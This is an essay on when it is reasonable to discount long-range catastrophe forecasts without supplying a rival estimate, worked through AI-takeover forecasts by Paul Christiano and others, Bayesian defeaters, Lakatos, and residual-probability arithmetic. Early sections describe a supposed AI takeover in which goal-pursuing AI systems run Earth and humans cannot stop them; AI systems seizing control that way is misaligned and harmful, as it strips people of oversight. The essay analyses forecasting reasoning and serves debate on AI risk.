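# When is it reasonable to discount a long-range catastrophe forecast without offering an alternative?

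## What does it mean to discount a forecast without replacing it?

A long-range catastrophe forecast is an estimate of how likely a disaster is over the coming years or decades. People have made such forecasts about nuclear war, famine, pandemics and climate change, and now make many about artificial intelligence. Some critics dispute a particular number or assumption, or offer their own forecast. Others reply only that nobody can predict such things. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle how worried someone who accepts it should be.

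To discount a forecast is to give the event a lower credence than the forecaster gives it, a credence being a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. (Economists also "discount" the future when they value later goods below present ones, which is a separate subject.)

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with such a forecast. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen taking on the US military. He found "high" hard to pin down, but put the chance of a takeover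 at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next twelve months at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, and he said his view had changed partly because of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

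Anyone who disagrees with the forecast should first check what it claims. Christiano's coin-flip estimate is conditional on AI development at full speed. He hopes governments will slow it down, and someone who is sure they will can put the chance well below one half without disputing any of his reasoning. The forecast is also about AI takeover, which he thinks is reasonably likely to kill many people but which could happen without extinction. Headlines have little room for these qualifications. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes the lectures as ringing a "three-year alarm bell", and Wells's subheading says AI will "probably" kill most of us, which is stronger than the words he quotes beneath it. Christiano did call an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability below one half.

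One reply is that nobody can extrapolate a process like that. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, of the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, recently gave a version of this reply in a video clip. She calls it "purely speculative" that machines will soon build machines smarter than people, because nobody can state the operations that such a machine would have to carry out, and anyone who could would have built it already. Her colleague Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that by this standard nobody could ever have expected any invention before making it. He borrows an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a tribe's chief planner asks a Stone Age thinker for a report on the future. To predict the wheel, the thinker must already know what a wheel looks like, and so is well on the way to having one. Häggström's argument is stronger,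 but Hattiangadi is partly right. Plenty of people rightly expected powered flight before anyone knew how to build an aeroplane, but that ignorance was still a rather good reason to distrust anybody who named the year.

### Undercutting and rebutting

A forecast, in these terms, is a credence that somebody states for a definite event in a definite period, sometimes under a condition. A prior probability, or prior, is the credence a person has before taking some particular piece of evidence into account. The rule for moving from the prior to a new credence is easiest to state in odds, that is, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

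odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if it is so ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose the odds of a fire in a house tonight are 1 to 1,000, and the smoke alarm is 200 times as likely to sound if there is a fire as if there isn't. If the alarm sounds, the odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

The householder then sees that the alarm's battery is low and remembers that a low battery makes it go off at random. The noise is now about as likely without a fire as with one, so the multiplier falls from 200 to roughly 1 and the credence drops back to one in a thousand. The philosopher John Pollock called this an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, but not evidence that the conclusion is false. Suppose instead that the battery is fine, and the householder searches every room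 and finds no fire. If the search would miss a real fire only once in a thousand times, the odds of a fire go from 1 to 5 down to 1 to 5,000. Pollock called this kind of evidence, which counts against the conclusion itself, a rebutting defeater.

The search lowered the householder's credence below the prior. Discovering the flat battery could at most return it to the prior, which would have been much higher than one in a thousand if someone had left a pan of oil on the stove.

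"Nobody can extrapolate a process like that" is an undercutting objection. It challenges the inference from past AI progress to Christiano's conclusion, and it could be true even if the takeover comes next spring. If the critic is completely right, the extrapolation no longer supports the conclusion. The critic is left with the credence they would have had without it, and the objection contains no information about what that credence is.

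### Generic and specific doubt

A second distinction, independent of Pollock's, is between generic skepticism and specific objections. Generic skepticism is an objection to a whole kind of forecast, for example that "nonlinear processes cannot be extrapolated". A specific objection is to a particular premise, parameter, dataset or step in one forecast. A simple way to tell them apart is to check whether the objection would still make sense if the forecast were about something else. Hattiangadi's objection is hard to classify because she disputes one premise, that machines will soon improve themselves, for a reason that would apply to any technology nobody has built yet.

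A critic could object to Christiano's forecast at many specific points. They might grant the mathematical results but argue that progress in mathematics overstates progress in general, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can check a business strategy or a military plan in the same way. This would undercut the inference from mathematics to other kinds of work. Another objection, discussed in Patel's interview, is that revenue growth is slowing even though the evaluator METR finds that AI progress has doubled in speed. If one would expect slow revenue growth from less capable systems, this is modest rebutting evidence. A critic could also accept Christiano's view that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, but argue that several methods together would do better.

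*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) allows more objections of this sort. It breaks the outlook of people like Christiano into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the ablest humans, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go, so a critic can accept the direction and dispute the speed. Generic skepticism doesn't let a critic accept one part and dispute another, because if nobody can extrapolate AI progress, then nobody can extrapolate it to a takeover by 2029, a takeover by 2090, or a long and harmless plateau.

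Generic doubt can still be useful. We can dismiss this week's horoscope without a specific objection to it, because the method behind all horoscopes has no record of success. A generic objection can also rebut a forecast. "Predicted dooms hardly ever arrive" covers a whole class of forecasts, but it is still evidence, good or bad, about whether this one will come true. But a critic who treats AI forecasts like horoscopes is making a claim about the whole class and has to be able to defend it.

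### Four things a critic may be doing

When someone says "you can't extrapolate that" and shrugs, the shrug can stand for at least four different positions.

The critic may think the event is less likely than the forecaster does, putting its probability below Christiano's figure of one half, for example. The critic doesn't need to give an exact figure (whether critics owe one is a separate dispute), but this is still a judgement about the event, and later evidence can count for or against it.

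The critic may be suspending judgement, which people easily confuse with thinking something unlikely. Someone who has examined a coin and gives heads a credence of 0.5 has a firm opinion about it, while someone asked which of two unfamiliar chess players will win may have no opinion at all. Some philosophers would describe that lack of opinion with a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, rather than a single number. A critic who suspends judgement about whether a takeover will happen has no basis for reassuring anyone that it won't.

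A different critic denies that any number here means anything. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked "why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?" Gold (2026), an engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Part of Gold's complaint is that people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert estimate. That is a fair complaint about publishing the number, and one can share it while privately holding a credence. The stronger thesis, that there is no number to hold, is natural for people who think of probability as a frequency in a long series of cases. On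 the credence reading, a number measures how confident somebody is, so it has a meaning even if it may be badly founded. People who hold the stronger thesis also do not always accept that if "10%" is meaningless, calling the risk "negligible" is meaningless too.

The critic may instead be advising against action. Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months, and he admits that few people agree. Someone could accept his 10% and still oppose the pause because it would be futile or do more harm than good. Because he bases the proposal partly on national security, it could also appeal to someone who thinks 10% is far too high. Gold cites with approval the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who calls it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear. That is also a judgement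 about conduct, and someone could hold it while assigning almost any probability to the catastrophe.

### How people argue about AI risk

The best evidence on how often people give the generic reply comes from *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of the Lex Fridman podcast's long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and a conclusion. It then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and identified the root of each disagreement, the earliest conflict that does not depend on another. In the 2026 revision, the debate on existential risk yields 7,477 pairs, built from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. About 40% of the roots are disputes over what causes what, and 26% are conflicting forecasts, although forecasts make up only 11% of the premises. Disputes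 over present facts account for 19%, values for 11% and definitions for 4%.

Among the optimistic arguments, Truong and colleagues list one under the heading that claims of AI doom are "epistemically invalid speculation". It holds that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom, because the scenarios are unfalsifiable and rely on unknown mechanisms, while a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. They found this argument in two chains of reasoning, from two speakers. They found a related argument in three chains, again from two speakers. It appeals to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to let them run. Speakers on this podcast seldom relied on either objection. Ten argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and eight that the danger lies in human misuse.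 Unlike the claim that nobody can know, the claim about the path could be proved wrong by events, and the mathematical results that moved Christiano bear directly on it.

The counts call for some caution. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and people may give more specific reasons when they have three hours to talk than when they have three minutes. The models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated. In the study's first version, they did this in 96% of the chains.

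The individual pairs are more informative than the totals because they show the different moves side by side. One point of conflict between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom is whether assigning probabilities is valid at all. Another, between the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon and Bostrom, is whether estimates of the risk warrant action. The investor Marc Andreessen, paired with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, combines two of the moves. He dismisses existential-risk arguments as unfalsifiable speculation, and he also treats the destruction of humanity by AI as highly improbable. He may have separate grounds for thinking it improbable, but the charge of speculation doesn't provide them. If that charge showed that no probability applies, it would rule out a low one too.

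Pessimists also argue from unpredictability. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the same podcast that superintelligent systems will be unpredictable, that nobody can test for every dangerous behaviour, and that the risk is therefore overwhelming. He starts from much the same premise about the limits of foresight as the skeptics but reaches the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a critic has only generic skepticism, with no specific premise to fault, no evidence that humans will keep control, and no defended prior to fall back on. Which of the four moves can that doubt alone support: a lower credence, suspended judgement, the denial that any number is meaningful, or advice against action?

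## Must a critic supply a rival forecast?

Forecasters often challenge their critics to produce a better forecast. The pseudonymous writer titotal faced this challenge in 2025, after criticizing in detail the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, and declining to offer a replacement. Christiano could say the same to anyone who thinks his 50-50 estimate is too high. The challenge may be a request for help with a decision, or it may be a claim that an objection fails unless the critic also offers a rival forecast. The second is much harder to defend, even though finding fault is easier than forecasting.

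### Using a theory and believing it

Economists have a slogan for the demand that critics supply an alternative, "it takes a theory to beat a theory". George Stigler used it in his price theory textbook, and wrote that people should use a theory that is right 51% of the time until a better one comes along. The macroeconomist Thomas Sargent said he followed the same rule for models. Munger (2022), in *It Takes a Model to Beat a Model*, quotes both and applies the rule to the models governments use to estimate a policy's effects on the economy.

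Munger's example of critics without a rival is the Austrian school of economics. Its members object that totals such as GDP or the price level lump together too many unlike things, and that the relations between these totals shift before anyone can use them. Munger sums up their message to the modellers as "you can't do that", which is close to what the generic skeptic says about AI. He thinks the Austrians are largely right but keep losing the policy argument, because officials have to choose something and the Austrians give them no basis for choosing. That may explain why a finance ministry keeps using a bad model, but it isn't a reason to believe the model's predictions. Munger describes the slogan as often stated and rarely justified.

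It can be reasonable to use a theory without having much confidence in its answers. Suppose a theory answers yes-or-no questions and gets 51% of them right, to use Stigler's figure. If nothing better is available, it makes sense to go with its answer every time, but the sensible credence in each answer is only 0.51. Stigler added that a theory that is right only half the time may be less economical than flipping a coin. So even under his rule, we can reject a theory in favor of a coin flip when nobody has proposed another theory.

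The best-known version of this demand in the philosophy of science comes from Imre Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968). His rule was that "there must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory." Lakatos distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravitation, but physicists gave the theory up only when Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought science should work this way because every theory faces counterexamples from the start, so scientists who dropped theories on refutation alone would have none left.

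The rule concerns which theory scientists should keep and develop. Lakatos called a theory better if it rules out more possible observations and some of its extra predictions have come true. He explicitly set aside the idea that a better theory is more probable, because he was developing Karl Popper's view that all theories are equally improbable. An astronomer in 1900 could have followed his advice and calculated everything with Newton's equations while being nearly certain that they were not quite right.

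Lakatos may not have meant the rule to cover everything, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points to his treatment of Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, they explained the failures after the event. Lakatos seems to have thought people could reasonably give up Marxism without a rival theory of where capitalism was heading. He probably also thought that nobody can predict history on that scale, in which case nobody could have supplied a rival. Marxism is closer to a long-range catastrophe forecast than the Mercury example is. Requiring a replacement before anyone could doubt such forecasts would protect them most in the fields where forecasting is hardest.

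Choosing a theory to work with means picking the best candidate, but the best candidate may not deserve belief. Someone might give three accounts of how AI will develop probabilities of 20%, 15% and 10%, and keep the other 55% for developments that nobody has described yet. Even the most likely account is then probably false. A rule of believing the best available forecast would also favor whoever publishes first. If Christiano's estimate of one half has to stand until somebody offers a better one, then an estimate of one in a million would have had to stand if a more optimistic forecaster had published first.

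### What a critic owes

In *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss (2012) imagines that an unqualified surgeon has killed his aunt in a routine operation. Geuss can say what is wrong, which is that she is dead and ought not to be. He cannot take the further step of describing in medical terms what would have had to be different for her to survive, or the step after that, telling the surgeon how to operate. Neither inability weakens his complaint.

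In the same way, a critic may show that a model counts one speed-up twice without knowing what a sound model of AI progress would look like. But while the aunt's death is plain to see, it is too early to tell whether a forecast for 2029 has failed, so the critic has to find the fault in the reasoning. The objection that "nobody can extrapolate a process like that" gives very little idea of where to look.

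Geuss suspects that people who ask for constructive criticism are often trying to shift the burden of proof. The directors of an oil company, for instance, can dismiss as unconstructive any complaint they couldn't act on without going bankrupt. Similarly, a forecaster who listens only to critics with a full set of probabilities for every year shuts out those who think nobody can produce a set worth having. Geuss thinks giving in to the demand can be as irresponsible as mindless destruction, but he doesn't conclude that critics owe nothing. He thinks nobody can settle in advance which attitude a case calls for.

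Todd (2024), in *Let's See You Do Better*, is more sympathetic to the challenge. He defends the norm that one may criticize a person by some standard only if one does better by that standard oneself. For example, a batter who has just struck out shouldn't shout at a team-mate for striking out. Yet Todd grants from the start that whether the critic does better has no bearing on whether the criticism is correct. In a scene he discusses from the 1940 film *Edison the Man*, Edison tells a workman that a spring is too strong and won't work. The workman says he would like to see Edison make a better one, and Edison replies that "a fellow can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one". Todd agrees with Edison if he is only pointing out a fact about the spring, but thinks the challenge may be appropriate if Edison is disparaging the workman's ability.

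Todd concedes that "Let's see you do better" can also be a way of telling critics that the job is harder than they realise. Forecasters may well be right about that, since anyone who tries to build a timeline will soon be guessing at the quantities they mocked the forecaster for guessing. But the difficulty excuses the forecaster without making the forecast more reliable, and if nobody can do better than a shaky extrapolation, that supports the skeptic.

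Critics may still owe something short of a forecast, such as a reason for their doubt. *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011), a paper in argumentation theory, proposes rules for a discussion between someone who makes a claim and someone who doubts it. In its example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism because it contains no phosphorus, and Wilma asks whether he is sure about the phosphorus. She hasn't claimed that there is any, so Bruce can't require her to prove it. He can ask why she doubts him, but she doesn't have to answer. The discussion goes better if she does, for example by mentioning another test for phosphorus, because Bruce then knows what objection to address. If she says outright that he is wrong, she must defend that claim. If she doubts something they both took for granted at the start, such as the rule that life needs phosphorus, she must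 explain why if he asks.

By these rules, a critic can ask "how do you know the trend will continue?" without offering a forecast, but needs an argument to claim that there will be no takeover. "Nobody can extrapolate a process like that" goes further than a question, though it may sound like one. Everyone extrapolates when they plan next year's budget or decide when to leave for the airport, presumably including the critic. A critic who rejects extrapolation wholesale is doubting a shared assumption, and so should explain why it fails for AI. This explanation demands much less of the critic than a rival forecast, and is more useful to the forecaster, who can check it.

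### Does a poor model beat none?

A more practical argument for requiring a rival forecast is that people need something to plan with, and even a rough model is better than none. In the debate over *AI 2027*, a skeptic answered with two cases from economics.

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, a hugely successful American textbook, put Soviet output at about half of American output and growing faster, and a graph projected both into the future. *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status* (Levy and Peart, 2006) uses three editions to work out when the Soviet economy was projected to overtake the American one. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) gives the dates from the 1980 edition.

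| Edition | Earliest overtaking | Latest overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 |

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having caught up with the United States. In the 1967 and 1970 editions, Samuelson attributed its disappointing growth to bad weather and a shorter working week. In the first three editions, both of his dates for catching up assume the fastest Soviet growth he thought respectable, and they differ only in the American growth rate. A student who took the two dates as the full range of uncertainty would have missed the possibility of slower Soviet growth.

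Samuelson was in good company. The Harvard Crimson (1960) reported a prediction by the Harvard economist Abram Bergson that the Soviets would probably catch up in the 1980s, with American growth at about 3.5% a year and Soviet growth at 7%. If one economy is half the size of another, the time it needs to catch up is

years = ln 2 ÷ ln((1 + its growth rate) ÷ (1 + the other's growth rate))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bergson's rates give about 21 years, which means 1981. If Soviet growth is 5% instead, the answer is 48 years, or 2008, and if it is 3.5% the Soviets never catch up. Nearly everything depends on one growth rate, and Levy and Peart argue that the people who produced the Soviet statistics had reasons to exaggerate it.

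A critic didn't need a theory of central planning to notice that American textbooks contradicted themselves about Soviet growth. *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart 2011) found that textbooks from 1960 to 1980 reported the Soviet economy growing faster than the American one while the ratio between the two stayed the same. McConnell's bestselling *Economics* put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963 and still did in 1990, after at least ten editions that reported faster Soviet growth. Textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner avoided the mistake. Levy and Peart think this is because both writers doubted how much a simple theory could explain without detailed knowledge of institutions, so a fairly general skepticism helped them avoid the error.

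The same history also offers an argument for having rival models. Levy and Peart suggest that the forecast lasted so long because economists had only one model of central planning, and giving it up would have looked like a failure of economics itself. Models in which Soviet planners pursued their own interests appeared only around 1990. Meanwhile, evidence against the forecast accumulated but did little to discredit it, much as Lakatos would have expected. The 2006 article rightly describes its evidence as anecdotal, since it examines three editions of one book.

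The other case is *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. It reported that since the Second World War, advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited it in support of spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five of the twenty countries. That error became famous, but it moved the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Reinhart and Rogoff had also omitted some early post-war years and given each country equal weight regardless of how long its debt had been above 90%, so one terrible year in New Zealand counted as much as nineteen years in Britain. After correcting all of this, Herndon, Ash and Pollin found average growth of 2.2% a year.

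Herndon, Ash and Pollin had no rival theory of how debt affects growth and didn't need one. Correcting the original analysis gave them a rival number, as often happens when an objection is specific enough. Their correction didn't rule out that debt slows growth. The most indebted countries still grew more slowly than those with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, which had grown by 3.2%, but their growth didn't collapse dramatically.

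A poor model can be worse than none. A finance minister who ignored debt and assumed that the most indebted countries grow as fast as those in the next band down would have been wrong by one percentage point, while one who trusted the published figure would have been wrong by 2.3. Similarly, a reader in 1961 who assumed that Soviet output would stay at half the American level would have matched the figure that the textbooks kept printing. Using no model here means guessing that things will stay roughly as they are, which is also an expectation about the future. Both cases were chosen because they are notorious failures, so they don't show how often rough models mislead.

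### A critic who gives a number

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gave this forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

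Much of the post is work that Anthropic had left undone. It lists what powerful AI must be able to do, including virtually all AI research and development without human help, and counts the prediction as false if AIs obviously can't do this at the start of July 2027. Because Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, the post also constructs some for it, in which AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and takes over research engineering entirely by December. The author expects a speed-up of about 1.75 times in December, with AIs typically managing tasks that take an engineer nearly a day. This figure is lower mainly because of a trend measured by METR. If that trend continues, AIs at the end of 2026 will complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time, which is well short of automating a whole profession.

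The author also says in advance that the 6% would rise to about 15% if engineers really are working three times as fast by June 2026 and AIs usually finish tasks of several weeks.

The outcome can favour one side's forecast over the other's only if the critic has given a probability, rather than saying only that nobody can know. The post takes Anthropic to mean a probability of roughly 50% that powerful AI arrives by the deadline, and the critic gives 6%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the odds shift towards the critic's view by a factor of about 1.9 (94% divided by 50%). If it has, they shift towards Anthropic's by a factor of about 8. A miss in July 2027 would therefore be rather weak evidence by itself, and the forecasts for 2026 matter because they provide more chances to compare the two views.

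The author's 6% doesn't strengthen the objections to Anthropic's reasoning. Without it, the gap between METR's trend and Anthropic's date would be just as wide. The number also has weaknesses, since it depends heavily on that trend, which the author admits had only a short track record of predictions. A second forecast can even repeat the first one's mistake, as happened when Bergson and Samuelson both trusted the Soviet growth rate.

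Numbers help most when somebody has to decide what to do. The same author thinks powerful AI is more likely than not within ten years and that society is "massively underpreparing" for it. A reader who had heard only that Anthropic's forecast was very unlikely to come true might have concluded that there was nothing to prepare for. People would plan very differently for "not by 2027" than for "not in our lifetime", so a critic who wants them to act on the objection has to say, at least roughly, which one applies.

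## What happens to the probability when the argument behind a forecast is weakened?

If a critic finds a serious weakness in a forecaster's argument but offers no alternative forecast, anyone who relied on the argument should reconsider how likely the catastrophe is. To work out the new probability, they also need to know how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were wrong, and critics seldom mention that number.

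### Two ways for the catastrophe to happen

Let C stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the forecaster's argument is sound". The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, and never both, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not-A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, we get

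P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not-A) × P(not-A)

P(C|A) is the probability of catastrophe that the forecaster's argument leads to. P(C|not-A) is the residual probability, the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound. It needn't be zero, since people often reach true conclusions by bad arguments.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this formula to reassuring estimates. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, which is correct if its argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

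One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and his co-authors cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built on that theory, or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

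Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance that the collider at Brookhaven would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about thirty steps, so if each step had one chance in ten thousand of containing an error, the whole analysis had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Although they had found a real flaw in the analysis, their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

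Ord and colleagues calculated how low the residual, the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, would have to be to keep the expected number of deaths from the Large Hadron Collider below a thousand. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in ten thousand, the residual would have to be under 0.15%. They called it the hardest part of the formula to estimate and admitted that "we really have very little idea" of its value. The collider has since run for years without a catastrophe, but one would expect that at any of these probabilities.

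Doubt raised the risk in these cases because the original estimates were so low that almost any estimate made without the argument would be higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubt lowers an extremely high estimate for the same reason. They also say that doubt hardly matters for moderate estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but this assumes the argument is very unlikely to be wrong. No argument about the next few decades of AI is anywhere near that reliable.

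### A worked example

For example, a forecaster's argument might, if sound, give a 30% chance of catastrophe. A reader at first thinks the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, but a critic then persuades the reader to lower that estimate to 40%.

Suppose the reader thinks the catastrophe very unlikely if the argument fails, and sets this residual probability at 0.02. Before the criticism, the argument would be sound in 800 of 1,000 cases like this one, with 240 catastrophes, and unsound in the other 200, with 4 more, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.244. After the criticism, the argument would be sound in only 400 cases, with 120 catastrophes, and unsound in 600, with 12 more, so the probability falls to 0.132. If the residual were 0.40 instead, the same criticism would raise the probability from 0.32 to 0.36.

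| Chance that the argument is sound | Total if the residual is 0.02 | Total if the residual is 0.40 | Total if nobody names a residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.132 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 to 1 |

The total is a weighted average of the forecaster's figure and the residual, and doubt about the argument shifts weight towards the residual. A critic who concludes from a weak argument that the risk is lower is therefore assuming that the residual is below the forecaster's 0.30. That residual is the critic's alternative forecast, even if the critic never states it. Without an estimate of the residual, the criticism widens the range of possible totals in both directions.

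The total also can't fall below the residual unless the forecaster's own figure is lower. Christiano, for example, calls the chance of an AI takeover a "coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Someone who sets the residual at 2% and wants to bring his figure down to 10% purely by doubting his argument must think the argument has only a one in six chance of being sound. If the residual is above 10%, doubting the argument can't bring the total down to 10%.

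A critic can misuse the formula by counting the same doubt twice. Christiano may have allowed for his own mistakes before saying "coin flip", in which case his figure is already P(C) and shouldn't be treated as P(C|A). A critic can also misuse the formula by ignoring how the argument fails, which affects the residual. If a critic shows that the forecaster overestimated how fast AI improves, most of the cases in which the argument fails involve slower AI, so the residual should probably be lower than if the error were unknown. By contrast, anyone who had noticed the lithium missing from the Castle Bravo calculation would have expected a bigger explosion. Specific objections like these can help set the residual, but "nobody can extrapolate a process like that" doesn't show which way the forecaster went wrong.

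### What is in the unknown part?

A doctor listing possible causes of a patient's symptoms should end the list with "something else". Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes how a newly discovered disease moves out of the catch-all and gets its own entry. The residual is a rather odd quantity because it measures how often a particular disaster happens within the catch-all, in cases that nobody has described.

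Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, illustrate the danger of leaving out a hypothesis. A food inspector tests five dishes from a kitchen for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. That result is about three million times as likely if the kitchen is careless, so if she considers only these two hypotheses, she should be nearly certain that it is. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in three thousand visits. It then occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain. Her evidence strongly favored one of her original hypotheses over the other, but neither was the best explanation.

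She couldn't use the third hypothesis in a calculation until she had thought of it. To test a hypothesis, we need to know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and we can't work that out for "something else". Samuel Ruhmkorff gives an astronomical example in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If the Earth's rotation completely explains the apparent motion of the Sun, astronomers can work out whether to expect the stars to shift position over the year. If it doesn't, some of the remaining possibilities predict a shift and others don't, so observing a shift is little evidence for or against them as a group.

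The philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed the catch-all in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind, suggested not giving it a number at all. John Earman considered treating it as a reserve of probability from which each new theory gets "shaved off", so that the older theories keep the probabilities they had. He wasn't satisfied with this, because later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller shares and because a scientific revolution also changes the older theories' probabilities. The statistician L. J. Savage, in remarks reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), thought "something else" was workable only for someone who could believe in good faith that it was rather improbable. In an exchange reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed giving the other hypotheses a probability of ε, a letter mathematicians usually use for very small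 quantities. George Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

Kyle Stanford's work on unconceived alternatives suggests that the number is often large. Stanford, a philosopher of science, studied cases in which scientists ruled out every rival they could think of and concluded that the remaining theory was true, but later scientists preferred a theory that none of them had thought of. According to Ruhmkorff, Stanford's unconceived alternatives are scientifically serious and fit the existing evidence at least as well as the best current theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on the nature of light. Even if an experiment rules out particles, Duhem asks, does it follow that light is a wave, or "is it forbidden to be anything else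 at all?" Twentieth-century physicists concluded that light was neither a stream of particles nor a wave.

Suppose there is probably at least one theory that nobody has thought of and that is about as good as the best one available. Then the catch-all hypothesis, that some unconsidered theory is true, deserves about as much probability as the best theory, so the best theory can never get much above one half. Ruhmkorff, who derives this limit, doubts Stanford has shown that such rivals probably exist. The historical cases show that people are bad at noticing good alternatives, but not that any given field has alternatives left to notice. And if people are that bad at judging whether they have considered every possibility, it is hard to know which fields still have good alternatives that nobody has thought of.

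Stanford wrote about fundamental science, but a skeptic about AI forecasts can borrow the argument, and I think it is the best support for saying that nobody has thought of everything. It supports a lower P(A). With the ceiling of one half and the figures above, the total lies between 0.15 and 0.65. The argument doesn't settle where in that range the total falls, because the things nobody has thought of include ways for AI to go wrong as well as ways for it to go right. Unlike rival theories of light, which contradict each other, rival accounts of how AI will develop may well end in the same catastrophe.

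### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In March 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen made an influential argument from unpredictability in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), first published on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would change, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such radical technologies, including AI. So when people predict a high risk of extinction from AI, Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" over arguing on their terms. On this view, all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely, and extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

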